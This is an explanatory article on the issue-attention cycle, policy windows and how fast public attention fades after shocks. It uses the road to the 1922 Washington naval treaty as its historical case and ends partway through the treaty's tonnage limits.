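# The issue-attention cycle and how long political windows for restraint stay open after a shock

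## What is the issue-attention cycle, and what is a post-shock window?

The issue-attention cycle is a model of public opinion that the American economist Anthony Downs published in 1972. In the model, public interest in a problem rises suddenly, stays high for a short time and then fades, often while the problem is still unsolved. The model is relevant to how long governments have to agree on limits if a war or large accident makes them possible.

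Restraint here means an agreed limit on building or using a capability that a state or company could otherwise pursue. It is hard to get in ordinary times because a government that gives up a weapon loses something it values and cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same. That calculation can change for a while after a shock, which is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Political scientists call this a focusing event. The post-shock window is the period afterwards in which governments can agree to limits they would refuse at other times. After the First World War, for example, the main naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap battleships they had already built or begun. By the late 1930s they were all building battleships again.

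### Downs's five stages

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) divided the cycle into five stages, which he thought could vary in length from issue to issue but almost always came in the same order. He wrote during a surge of American concern about pollution and wanted to know how long it would last. He started from the claim that the public's sense of crisis has less to do with real conditions than with a regular pattern of rising interest and then boredom. If he was right, people may not be most willing to act on a danger when it is greatest.

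In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed about it, but most people pay no attention. Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse at this stage than after the public has become interested, and he gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. Typically a dramatic series of events, rather than worsening conditions alone, moves a problem out of this stage, as the riots of 1965 to 1967 in American cities did for the problems of the ghettos.

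The next stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, when people are frightened by the problem but confident that society can solve it fairly soon. Downs traced this confidence to an American habit of treating obstacles as external to society, so that enough effort can remove them without fundamental change. Public pressure on political leaders to claim that every problem has a solution adds to it. Downs suspected that "older and perhaps wiser cultures" were more pessimistic, which is one reason for care in applying the model to other countries. This stage looks like the best one for anyone who wants a limit agreed, because the public wants action and has not yet seen what it will require.

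In the stage of realising the cost, people gradually learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices by large groups. They also learn that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit someone, often millions of people. Downs used the example of cars, which cause congestion and much of the smog but also give mobility to the millions who keep buying them. Sometimes a technical fix removes the harm without anyone giving up much beyond the money, and Americans tend to assume at first that such a fix exists for nearly every problem. But Downs thought that the most pressing social problems usually involved one group exploiting another or keeping for itself something that others want.

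Once people know the cost, their interest gradually declines, almost without anyone noticing. Some get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Most feel some mixture of these. Meanwhile, another issue has usually reached its own stage of alarmed discovery, and it attracts more attention because it is newer. A cheaper or better-designed proposal might ease the discouragement, but its drafters can't control what else happens that year.

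In the post-problem stage, the issue sits in what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals of interest. Any institutions and programmes that governments set up while interest was high almost always persist, and they often have some effect after the public has moved on. Interest can also revive when the issue becomes linked to whatever problem now dominates public attention. For these reasons, Downs expected a problem that has been through the cycle to receive more attention and public effort, on average, than one the public has never discovered.

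His own test case seems to have gone roughly that way. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of about a decade of polls, found that people had largely stopped mentioning pollution when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had lasted. The Office of Economic Opportunity, his example of an institution that survives the loss of public attention, did not survive it by very long. The agency had been at the centre of the "War on Poverty" in the 1960s and still existed in 1972, on a budget far below what the task required. Congress replaced it with a successor agency three years later and abolished the successor in 1981.

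### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs did not think that every problem behaves like this. Those that do, he wrote, generally have three features to some degree.

One characteristic of a problem that goes through the cycle is that most people suffer from it much less than a minority does. That minority may number in the millions, but Downs put it at usually less than 15 per cent of the population. Everyone else has to be reminded of the problem because they don't encounter it in their daily lives.

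Another characteristic of these problems is that the suffering comes from social arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. In Downs's example, American drivers and the highway lobby gained from a ban on spending fuel-tax money on the public transport that the urban poor badly needed. Such groups have the motive and the means to resist a solution.

The remaining feature is that the problem is not, or is no longer, intrinsically exciting. While television showed riots every night, the public thought about their causes, but interest fell sharply when the riots or the coverage stopped. Simonpoli, in a student guide to the model, quotes Downs's explanation that much of the public consumes news as entertainment, so a problem has to stay dramatic to keep their attention.

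Each of the three features removes something that would otherwise keep people watching or keep politicians under pressure. The same reasoning applies to cases Downs never considered. A problem that hurts nearly everyone, or that keeps producing dramatic events, should hold attention longer than the model predicts. A world war is an obvious candidate, but only the interwar record can show whether it fits.

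In a handbook chapter on the essay, Gupta (2015) describes its focus as domestic policy, particularly American environmental policy. The model has limits when applied to an arms treaty, which needs the consent of foreign governments whose publics may be at other points in the cycle or may have little say. Petersen's *Revisiting Downs' Issue-Attention Cycle*, however, applies the model to international terrorism and argues that, with minor changes, it could also explain public support for failed foreign policies.

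A more basic difficulty, which Peters and Hogwood (1985) point out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, is that Downs based the model on his perception of the ecology issue, without any quantitative analysis of how prominent issues were. He did not say how many months or years each stage lasts. Peters and Hogwood also found him ambiguous about which problems the cycle covers, because he says in one place that it governs "most key domestic problems" and in another that not all major social problems go through it. The five stages therefore give an order of events and some reasons for it, but any figure for how long the public stays interested has to come from later researchers who tested the model against data.

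### Kingdon's policy window

Downs wrote mainly about the public and said much less about how governments use its attention while they have it. The usual starting point for that question is the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise his framework as three streams of activity. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds the ideas and worked-out proposals that people inside and outside government develop and keep alive. The political stream covers the circumstances that make leaders more or less willing to act, such as a change of government or a shift in what they take the public mood to be.

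The framework assumes the streams run largely independently of one another. Kingdon took this from an older theory of how organisations decide, the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which people with problems, people with solutions and people with authority drift in and out, and the outcome depends a good deal on which people, problems and solutions happen to be present at the same time. A policy window is an opportunity, often brief, to join the three streams. Somebody usually has to join them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put time, energy and resources into showing that their preferred proposal answers the problem of the day.

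A shock directly affects only the problem stream, not the other two. *During Disaster* (2021) lists focusing events alongside two other sources of information about problems: indicators, which are statistics that document a change, and feedback from existing government programmes. Indicators and feedback are often too weak to attract attention by themselves, which is why Kingdon wrote that problems "need a little push" from a crisis or disaster. If no workable proposal exists on the day of the disaster, someone has to produce one while people are still paying attention.

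Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that solutions may have to exist before policymakers turn to a problem, because attention often shifts to a new problem before anyone can work through options from scratch. They write that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone has had the chance to use them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also lists windows that close before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them among the consequences of managing an agenda badly.

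Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists reasons windows close, which go back to Kingdon: the crisis passes, the problem appears to have been fixed, a key official leaves, people come to think that the effort is going nowhere, or no single proposal wins out over its competitors. Fading public interest may lie behind some of these, but a minister can resign or two rival drafts can deadlock while the issue still dominates the news.

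The post-shock window is a narrower idea than Kingdon's policy window, which can also open after an election or a change in the national mood, sometimes predictably, and can lead to any sort of policy. It is also more demanding, because restraint between rivals needs several governments to be willing at once. Suppose three governments would each accept a limit for two years, but the second becomes willing six months after the first, and the third six months after the second. All three would then be willing to sign for only one year. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, a study of the Obama administration's 2009 shift towards military-run Myanmar, gives some support for this caution. It argues that foreign-policy windows can be small or large and may be harder to exploit than the success stories suggest.

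### Three clocks

The length of a window can mean any of at least three periods, which start and end at different times.

The attention clock measures how long the public attends to the problem. It starts with the shock, and researchers can read it from news coverage or from polls. A convenient unit is the half-life of attention, the time in which attention falls by half after its peak. With a half-life of three months and a steady rate of decline, a sixteenth of the peak would be left after a year. (The three months are only for illustration. If Downs was right that attention settles above its old level, the curve would also flatten out before it got near zero.)

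The negotiation clock measures the post-shock window in the strict sense, which is how long governments remain willing to negotiate and able to agree. The window can outlast public interest because leaders have made promises, officials have instructions and a conference has a date. It can also close early if a government whose agreement is essential is replaced or decides it would be better off without a limit.

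The treaty clock measures how long a limit holds, from when it takes effect until the agreement expires, a party withdraws, or the parties ignore it. That duration may depend on when the agreement is signed relative to Downs's stages. Peters and Hogwood noticed that Downs never made clear whether the public realises the cost before or after the government has acted, and they thought the order made a great difference. If the government has already acted, the surge of interest has produced programmes and agencies that will not "automatically self-destruct" when people discover the cost.

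They distinguish three things that can happen to such an agency afterwards. In maintenance, it carries on with the same task. In termination, the government abolishes it without replacing it, and in succession, another body takes over similar work. An arms limit can likewise be kept, dropped or replaced by a new agreement. But the comparison slightly overstates how durable treaties are, because a domestic agency has staff who want to keep their jobs and clients who want to keep their benefits, while a bare promise between rival navies may have no such defenders. Lock-in refers to features that make up for this, such as an institution, a budget or barriers to leaving, and that keep an agreement working after attention has faded.

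It is easy to confuse how long news coverage lasts, how long negotiators have to agree on a limit, and how long the limit holds. Negotiators may have had much less than fourteen years to reach a limit that held for fourteen years, and talks have not necessarily failed because news coverage collapsed after three months.

### Naval terms

The longest record for comparing the three clocks comes from warships, and following it requires some naval terms. Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the heavily gunned ships by which navies measured their strength. A battlecruiser carried guns like a battleship's but usually had less armour so that it could go faster. Cruisers were smaller ships that navies used to scout, protect merchant shipping and attack the enemy's. Tonnage is the weight of water a ship displaces, and negotiators could cap it for a single ship or a whole fleet. They could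 also set the relative sizes of fleets by a ratio. The 1922 treaty did this for capital ships, with a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, so Japan could keep three tons for every five that each of the others kept. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many cruisers a navy could build. A cruiser built right up to those limits was called a treaty cruiser.

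## Does public attention really follow the cycle, and how fast does it fade?

Later researchers found that attention to most problems does rise and fall, and a few measured how fast. After a hurricane, online attention can halve within days. But the decline usually slows well before attention reaches zero, and people can stay concerned about a problem long after they stop naming it as urgent.

### Peaks in American government, 1933 to 1982

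Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in changes in the structure of the American federal government. Using the *United States Government Manual*, they recorded each time the government set up, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted the 2,071 events by policy area and decade. They preferred this measure to budgets because a budget can grow without political interest, for instance when more people qualify for a benefit, while someone has to decide to create or close an agency.

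Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Defence had 250 of its 411 changes in the 1940s, and the environment had two-thirds of its changes in the 1970s. The peaks came at different times, as one would expect if issues compete for attention. Agriculture and commerce peaked during the New Deal, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and energy and health in the 1970s. Natural resources fitted the single-peak pattern least well. It had 26 per cent of its changes in the 1930s, 8 per cent in the 1950s and 29 per cent in the 1970s, so an issue can return after a generation.

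Peters and Hogwood then compared activity before and after the peak. In five areas, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. They could not make the comparison for areas that peaked in the 1930s or the 1970s, which were at the edges of their data. The result supports Downs's view that a problem which has been through the cycle gets more attention afterwards than an undiscovered one. Downs said little about what governments do once the public has moved on, but Peters and Hogwood found that they keep rebuilding the organisations they set up during the surge. In commerce, replacements of existing organisations rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

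The 66 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. The "1930s" in the data last less than seven years and the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, which makes the time before a peak look quieter and the time after it busier. Adjusted for the actual number of years, the published counts give transport about 2.2 changes a year before its peak decade and 1.8 after it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five, fell from 2.3 to 1.5. Education is among the five, but its busiest decade was the 1970s, so it has no later period to compare. Of the five, only defence, international affairs and welfare were clearly more active after their peak decades. Defence and international affairs are the areas closest to arms limitation, though the Korean War accounts for some of the later activity in defence.

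Peters and Hogwood also checked the peaks in government activity against 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade. In four more, including the environment, government activity peaked a decade later, and in the remaining one, welfare, it peaked first. So governments seem to respond to public concern, sometimes late. But data by decade can't show whether a window lasted three months or three years. Peters and Hogwood also warned that wars and energy crises may not follow Downs's pattern, since the Second World War would not have gone away if people had lost interest in it.

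### Monthly data from Canada

Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, counted monthly mentions of six issues, including nuclear energy and acid rain, in the Canadian parliament and press from 1977 to 1992. He looked for regular rhythms using spectral analysis, which breaks a series of numbers into cycles of different lengths. He reasoned that if crises opened windows at random, the result should be close to a flat line.

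Mentions of all six issues in parliament varied over time. Mentions of acid rain rose and fell on yearly and half-yearly cycles, and mentions of nuclear energy on four-month and six-month cycles. Howlett connected these cycles to the parliamentary calendar. All six issues came up more often around throne speeches, in which a Canadian government sets out its plans, and total mentions were high in the months before and just after elections. Many of the correlations were weak, but press coverage explained the mentions even less well, since it clearly rose and fell before they did only on capital punishment, by two months. He concluded that random events rarely open windows. An earlier test on nuclear energy and acid rain had also given him little support for Downs's cycle.

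This is surprising for nuclear energy, because the period includes the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. However, the test can't rule out a series of unpredictable shocks, each followed by a gradual decline, because that pattern would not produce a flat line either. Soroka (1999), in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, also found major flaws in Howlett's data, statistics and reading of the theories. The more modest finding, that part of what looks like political attention is simply the legislature's timetable, is still plausible.

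### Which disasters lead to action

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated their policy field. Interest groups often mobilised afterwards, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. Birkland calls such shocks "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention a disaster will attract.

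A new agenda doesn't always lead to a new policy. School shootings, for example, attract great attention in the United States but seldom change the law. According to *During Disaster*, which Birkland co-wrote, single events tend not to open policy windows. Windows open more often after people experience the same problem repeatedly, and they last about as long as the public and the media stay focused on the disaster and recovery.

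In lecture slides titled *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) listed the measures that followed major earthquakes, most of them in California. The dates show how long legislators took:

| Earthquake | Measures that followed | Delay in calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Field Act and Riley Act, 1933 | 0 |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Fault zoning, 1972; hospital safety, 1973; Seismic Safety Commission, 1975 | 1, 2 and 4 |
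| Coalinga, 1983 | Unreinforced masonry law, 1986 | 3 |
| Mexico City, 1985 | Earthquake hazards reduction and essential services buildings, 1986 | 1 |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Public buildings bond and seismic hazards mapping, 1990 | 1 |
| Northridge, 1994 | Hospital retrofit and marine oil terminal programmes, 1994 | 0 |

Nine of these twelve measures came in the year of the earthquake or the year after. The list leaves out earthquakes that led to no law, so we can't tell from it how often an earthquake leads to one. But it does show that laws can come years after the news coverage has ended. Birkland traces the federal earthquake programme of 1977 partly to the Alaskan earthquake of 1964, an even longer delay. Scientists, engineers and a few politicians had kept the subject on the agenda in between.

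Hurricanes have led to much less policy change than earthquakes. As far as Birkland could tell, only Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had a comparable influence on state policy. A large professional community pressed for a national earthquake programme, but only a small one did so for hurricanes, which agrees with Kingdon's view that someone has to have a solution ready. People also dread earthquakes more because they come without warning. Better engineering can reduce earthquake damage, while protection against hurricanes often requires unpopular restrictions on where people may build, a difference close to Downs's point about cost.

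### Media storms

Attention may also have to pass a certain level before it affects politicians much. *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) compared front-page stories in the *New York Times* with hearings in the US Congress from 1996 to 2006. In ordinary periods, more coverage of a topic led to a roughly proportional increase in hearings on it. During a media storm, a sudden and large surge in coverage of one topic, each additional story had a greater effect.

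Walgrave and colleagues give two reasons why minor stories packed into a few weeks could influence Congress more than the same number spread out over time. First, Congress can hold only so many hearings, and politicians receive far more information than they can act on, so they ignore most weak signals. Second, when coverage surges, politicians start watching one another, and nobody wants to be the last to respond. Walgrave and colleagues don't claim that the press acts independently of events, since a bad enough disaster would produce both the stories and the hearings.

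Coverage alone is probably not enough to make legislators act. When Poynter, an American journalism institute, interviewed the political scientist Danny Hayes in 2015 about the killing of two journalists in Virginia, coverage was already falling after one week. Hayes thought media attention was probably necessary for action on an issue like gun control, which gets attention only sporadically, but he saw little evidence that it causes action by itself.

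### Days, weeks and the long tail

The best figures for the half-life of attention come from what people write and search for online. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) tracked how often people used the names of storms and fitted two half-lives to each storm, one for the steep early fall and one for the later, slower decline. The half-lives were 2.9 and 29.3 days for Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and 3.5 and 37.1 days for Florence in 2018. For fifteen of the storms, from 2009 to 2019, the first half-life ranged from about ten hours to three and a half days.

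The slower half-life is less certain. It was between 7 and 37 days for eight of the fifteen storms and 322 days for one. For each of the other six it was 693.1 days, which is what the formula gives when attention declines by 0.1 per cent a day. That value probably reflects a limit in the fitting procedure, not years of people talking about those storms.

Company data show a similar pattern. Parse.ly's *Hurricanes and wildfires cause spikes in local online attention*, a web analytics firm's study of page views, found that national attention to the storms of 2018 faded a few days after they hit, while attention in the worst-affected areas persisted. According to its headline, attention to global warming did not rise in the same way, so interest in a disaster may not extend to the problem behind it. The property site Redfin recorded how often its users clicked on the climate-risk section of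 a listing. According to MBA Newslink's *Redfin*, the rate rose from 3.3 per cent in the week before Hurricane Helene to a peak of 4.1 per cent when Hurricane Milton made landfall, then returned to normal a few weeks later.

Shocks may also attract less attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* tracked a year of Google searches for each of eighteen hurricanes, six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six from during it and six from after. Searches were significantly lower in the two later groups. The paper attributes this to the flood of information and misinformation together with political polarisation, but with only six storms in each group, differences between the storms could account for some of the drop.

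Hurricanes end within days, so these half-lives are probably too short for a war or a technological accident that keeps producing news.

### Concern that outlasted attention

The evidence hardest to reconcile with a simple version of the cycle comes from pollution, Downs's own example. When Gallup asked Americans in 1965 which three of ten national problems should get the most government attention, 17 per cent chose pollution, and in April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53 per cent did. By the time of the Resources for the Future review, pollution had largely dropped off people's lists of the biggest problems, as Downs predicted.

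Pollsters who asked directly about pollution found rising concern. The share of Americans who called air pollution a "very serious" problem rose from 34 per cent in 1973 to 66 per cent in late 1976, and for water pollution from 40 to 67 per cent. In 1977, 47 per cent thought the government was spending too little on the environment and only 11 per cent thought it was spending too much.

Both sets of polls can be right, because public attention had fallen but public opinion had not. In their handbook chapter on Downs's essay, Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) distinguish attention, the priority people give to one issue among many, from opinion, what they believe and want.

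The polls fit less well with Downs's explanation of why interest fades. If people had turned away because they had learned what a solution would cost, they would probably have become less willing to pay. Instead, the share who preferred higher prices and taxes to more pollution rose from 60 per cent in 1975 to 68 per cent in 1977. When the question mentioned jobs, however, 42 per cent put industrial production and employment first, and 29 per cent put cutting pollution first. Competition from inflation, unemployment and the energy crisis seems to explain the lost attention better than discouragement does.

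Environmental concern also survived a later recession. The political scientist Robert Rohrschneider, quoted in *Political interest in environmental issues persisted despite economic recession* (Diepenbrock, 2015), found people just as concerned after the 2008 crisis as they had been in 2000 and 1993. He had expected the crisis to push the subject aside.

### Attention to foreign affairs

Downs limited his claim to domestic issues, so other research has to show whether attention to war and diplomacy follows the same pattern. The political scientist Gabriel Almond argued that it does in *The American People and Foreign Policy* (1950). He thought most Americans paid little attention to foreign affairs in normal times, reacted to a crisis with a strong but shallow mood, and returned to private concerns once the danger seemed to have passed. His evidence included polls on the country's most important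 problem, in which the share of people who named a foreign one swung widely. If this mood theory was right, public support for an international commitment might disappear soon after the crisis that produced it.

William Caspary tested the theory in 1970 and rejected its main conclusion. He pointed out that when polls ask people to name the most important problem, fewer may name a foreign one simply because prices have risen or workers have gone on strike at home. He looked instead at polls from the 1940s and 1950s that had repeatedly asked whether the United States should take an active part in world affairs, and found that the answers were much steadier. He concluded that Americans had a strong and stable "permissive mood" towards international involvement.

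The pollution polls showed the same split between attention and opinion. This suggests that a government negotiating a limit two years after a war may still have the public's consent, although few voters will press for the limit or punish the government for failing to get one. But a public that consents to an active foreign policy doesn't necessarily support restraint, and might accept a new fleet as readily as a treaty. Both men also relied only on American polls.

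### A simple model of the window

The idea of a half-life can be turned into a rough estimate of how long a window lasts. Suppose that attention peaks at a level A and halves every h weeks, and that politicians stop acting once it falls below a threshold B. After t weeks, attention stands at A × 2^(−t/h). Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives:

length of the window = h × log₂(A/B)

The logarithm is the number of times attention can halve before it reaches the threshold. If the half-life is 2 weeks and the peak is 16 times the threshold, attention can halve four times, so the window lasts 8 weeks. A shock twice as large adds one halving, which extends the window by only 2 weeks. Doubling the window to 16 weeks would require a peak 256 times the threshold with the same half-life, or a half-life of 4 weeks with the same peak.

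These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has measured B, which must vary between countries and issues. Walgrave and colleagues describe the threshold at which politicians start to react strongly, but politicians may stop reacting strongly at a different level.

The model also leaves out the long tail that often appears in the data. Suppose nine-tenths of the attention at the peak has a half-life of 3 days and the rest has a half-life of 30 days, roughly the two speeds measured for Hurricane Harvey. Attention then takes about 23 days to fall to a sixteenth of its peak, instead of the 12 it would take if all of it faded at the faster rate. A shock twice as large would keep attention above that same level for about 50 days. Once the fast-fading part is gone, each doubling of the shock adds about a month, so the small group who stay interested largely determines how long the window lasts.

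A second shock can keep the window open longer than a bigger first one would. In the original example, with a half-life of 2 weeks, attention falls to twice the threshold after 6 weeks. If another shock of the same size comes then, attention rises to 18 times the threshold and the window stays open for a little over 14 weeks in total. A single shock of double the size would have kept it open for 10 weeks.

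## How did the end of the First World War lead to a naval treaty in 1922?

The armistice of 11 November 1918 left the winning countries tired of war, but their governments did not sign a treaty limiting their battle fleets until 6 February 1922. For the first two years they kept planning new battleships, and the one serious attempt to open talks in Washington failed. The conference that produced the treaty originated in a US Senate resolution of December 1920, which its sponsor introduced partly to embarrass supporters of the League of Nations.

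### Rivals after the armistice

With the German fleet gone, the victors began comparing their navies. According to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, Britain had 42 capital ships in service in January 1919, the United States 16 and Japan 14. If each country finished the ships it had authorised, the totals by 1923–24 would be 43, 35 and 22, and the American ships would be newer and more heavily armed than the British. Ten days after the armistice, US Navy planners were writing about Britain as a potential enemy. The navy's General Board, a committee of senior admirals, wanted to double the large building programme that Congress had approved in 1916. Japan's navy had agreed in 1918 to delay its expansion for two years, but only in return for more money afterwards.

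British and American officials discussed the problem during the 1919 Paris peace conference. Meetings between the heads of the two navies produced no agreement. Colonel Edward House, President Woodrow Wilson's adviser, then reached a preliminary agreement with Britain's Lord Robert Cecil. House said that the United States was ready to "abandon or modify" the proposed doubling once the peace treaty was signed and the League of Nations, the new international body for preventing wars, existed. It would also consider postponing work on the 1916 ships. In return, Britain stopped opposing an exemption from the League's authority for the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy against European interference in the Americas. Both men accepted that the two countries should reach some arrangement on the relative size of their fleets.

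This was the first sign that the two largest navies might settle their rivalry by agreement, but the main American concession depended on the League. The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies and Germany signed that June, disarmed only Germany and left the League to plan reductions for everyone else. In July House reported that Britain and the United States were starting to treat each other as Britain and Germany had before the war.

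### Eighteen months of the League fight

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to assume that no major war would come within ten years, an assumption later known as the Ten Year Rule. It also decided to try again for naval limits with the Americans, and Lord Grey, a former foreign secretary, went to Washington to explore the idea. By Hall's account his mission was a spectacular failure. Nobody would talk to him about naval limits because Wilson was ill, Congress was absorbed in the argument over the League, and the Navy Department did not want to endanger its building programme.

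The argument over the League was about whether the Senate should ratify the peace treaty, which would have made the United States a member. Hall estimates that this argument prevented any progress on arms limitation for eighteen months, until the presidential election of November 1920 settled the matter against the League. The League and a naval treaty were both meant to prevent the next war, so they were competing remedies for the same problem, whereas Downs expected new problems to push old ones aside.

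The League's American supporters were not pressing for a smaller navy either. Wilson had included arms limitation in his plans for the peace, but he thought the League would need a large American fleet to enforce its decisions, and he needed the votes of senators who wanted a large fleet for other reasons. Once it was clear that the United States would stay out of the League, his navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, argued in his report for 1920 that limitation was desirable but unthinkable for a country standing alone.

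### Borah's resolution

William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, was an unlikely person to reopen the subject. He had supported the naval expansion of 1916 and had helped lead the senators who rejected the League on any terms. After the election, the League still invited the United States to send a representative to its arms talks, and Thomas Walsh, a Democratic senator, proposed that the Senate support the idea. Borah wanted arms talks without the League. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, he also wanted to disprove Wilson's claim that a country outside the League would have to arm more heavily.

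On 14 December 1920 he introduced a resolution asking the president to negotiate with Britain and Japan for a 50 per cent cut in naval building over five years. The proposal was easy to explain because it involved only three countries and one number. Two days later *Practical Disarmament* (1920), an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, welcomed it as timely because the League's plans had amounted to no more than a wish. The editorial blamed Japan for this.

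The response surprised even Borah. Newspaper polls showed wide support for limitation, and politicians and naval officers began to endorse it, some with reservations. Daniels's statements that month show how awkward the subject had become. On the day of the resolution, he told the House of Representatives that the time had not come to reduce the navy, according to the newspaper report *Idaho Senator Urges Cut In*. By 29 December, according to Century Ireland's *America increases naval expenditure while calling for worldwide disarmament*, he was urging the president-elect, Warren Harding, to call an international conference on armaments.

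The resolution did not get through the Senate despite public support. The Evening Post's *Reduction of Programmes* (1921) reported that the Foreign Relations Committee approved an amended version on 20 January 1921. Borah's opponents then stripped it of its content and blocked a second resolution, for a six-month pause in building while the Senate studied whether battleships were still worth having. In February Borah tried to attach a call for a conference to the navy's annual funding bill, which The Press' *Disarmament* (1921) reported in a single sentence.

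Harding took office in March and was no keener on naval talks. He told Congress on 12 April that he preferred to limit the number of sailors, and he thought talks would have to wait until the United States had formally made peace with Germany. In May the funding bill came back to the Senate. Borah again demanded a conference, and this time threatened to filibuster the bill. Harding gave way after two weeks, in exchange for extra money for the navy. By 30 May a member of the British parliament was asking the prime minister, David Lloyd George, about the Senate's unanimous vote, as Hansard (1921) records. Lloyd George answered that no invitation had arrived.

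Borah took more than five months and several attempts to turn popular support into a vote. He succeeded when he tied the proposal to a bill that the president needed. This fits Howlett's point about the legislative calendar and suggests that a campaign may need to last until the next vote its opponents can't avoid.

### From the announcement to the opening

Harding then moved quickly, mainly because the British might have called a conference first. Lloyd George was caught between an Admiralty that wanted new ships and a Treasury that refused to pay for them, and a conference offered him a way out. Harding wanted to host it to take foreign policy back from the Senate, and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, wanted to control the agenda.

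On 8 July 1921 Hughes cabled the other governments to ask whether they would come to Washington. The British accepted orally on 10 July (Harvey, 1921, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State*). Harding's announcement went to the press the same day and appeared in the newspapers on 11 July, the date Hall gives.

Diplomats spent the following weeks arguing about the agenda. Hughes wanted to discuss China and the Pacific alongside navies because he hoped to replace the alliance between Britain and Japan, which he saw as the greatest danger to the United States. According to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, the British asked for a preliminary meeting on those questions, first in London and then in Bar Harbor, Maine, and dropped the idea only at the start of August. Japan hesitated before accepting the wider agenda on 26 July. Formal invitations went out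 on 11 August.

Borah disliked the combination, fearing that quarrels over Asia would ruin the naval talks. In his article *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament, September 1921*, he argued that countries would settle their Pacific disputes more easily if they limited their armaments first. But the eventual bargain over Japan's fleet depended on negotiating both subjects together.

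The Americans had first suggested opening on 11 November, the third anniversary of the armistice. They buried an unknown soldier that day and opened the conference the next. In their speeches in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes (1921) both drew on the memory of the war. Harding mentioned the burial and spoke for "a war-wearied world". The war could still move an audience, and the timing can only have helped.

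### Hughes's opening proposal

Delegates expected general speeches on the first day. Hughes reminded them that the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had discussed limiting arms but produced only resolutions on the subject. He then read out a list of ships to be scrapped.

Hughes and Harding had overruled their own admirals to prepare it. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a lecture by Braisted (1991), describes how the navy's General Board proposed that the powers keep building until the American and British battle fleets reached a million tons each and Japan's reached 600,000. Hughes instead chose a "stop now" plan, which halted construction at about half those levels. He drew on advice from the assistant navy secretary, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., and a naval captain, William Pratt.

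Hughes proposed that nobody build capital ships for ten years and that the three largest navies scrap 66, counting ships still under construction. The United States would give up about 846,000 tons, Britain about 583,000, including ships it had only ordered, and Japan about 449,000. The American share included 15 new ships on which the government had already spent more than $330 million. The Associated Press's *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) called the plan "more drastic and far-reaching" than the keenest supporters of disarmament had dared to hope.

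The British delegation had no plan of its own. The committee that coordinated British defence policy had taken up the subject only in the two weeks before the delegates sailed, and it could not agree on how large the fleet should be or whether Britain needed new battleships. As Kingdon's framework would predict, the side with a finished proposal set the terms. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had defended a large building programme in London, but the day after Hughes's speech he told the delegation that he could accept the ratio and the list of ships. At the next full session Arthur Balfour, who led the delegation, accepted Hughes's plan "in spirit and in principle".

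Settling the remaining disputes took most of the next three months. Beatty objected to the ten-year pause because shipyards would stand idle and the fleet would age all at once, and Lloyd George overruled him in December. Japan wanted seven tons for every ten that Britain and the United States each kept. Its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, settled for six because he thought his country could not win a building race against the Americans. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands near Japan, and a looser agreement among four powers replaced Japan's alliance with Britain. France asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships, twice what Hughes had offered, and gave way after he appealed directly to the French prime minister, Aristide Briand.

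### What the treaty limited

The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) names every capital ship each country could keep and sets a ceiling on the total tonnage of the ships that would eventually replace them:

| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling for replacement capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
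| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

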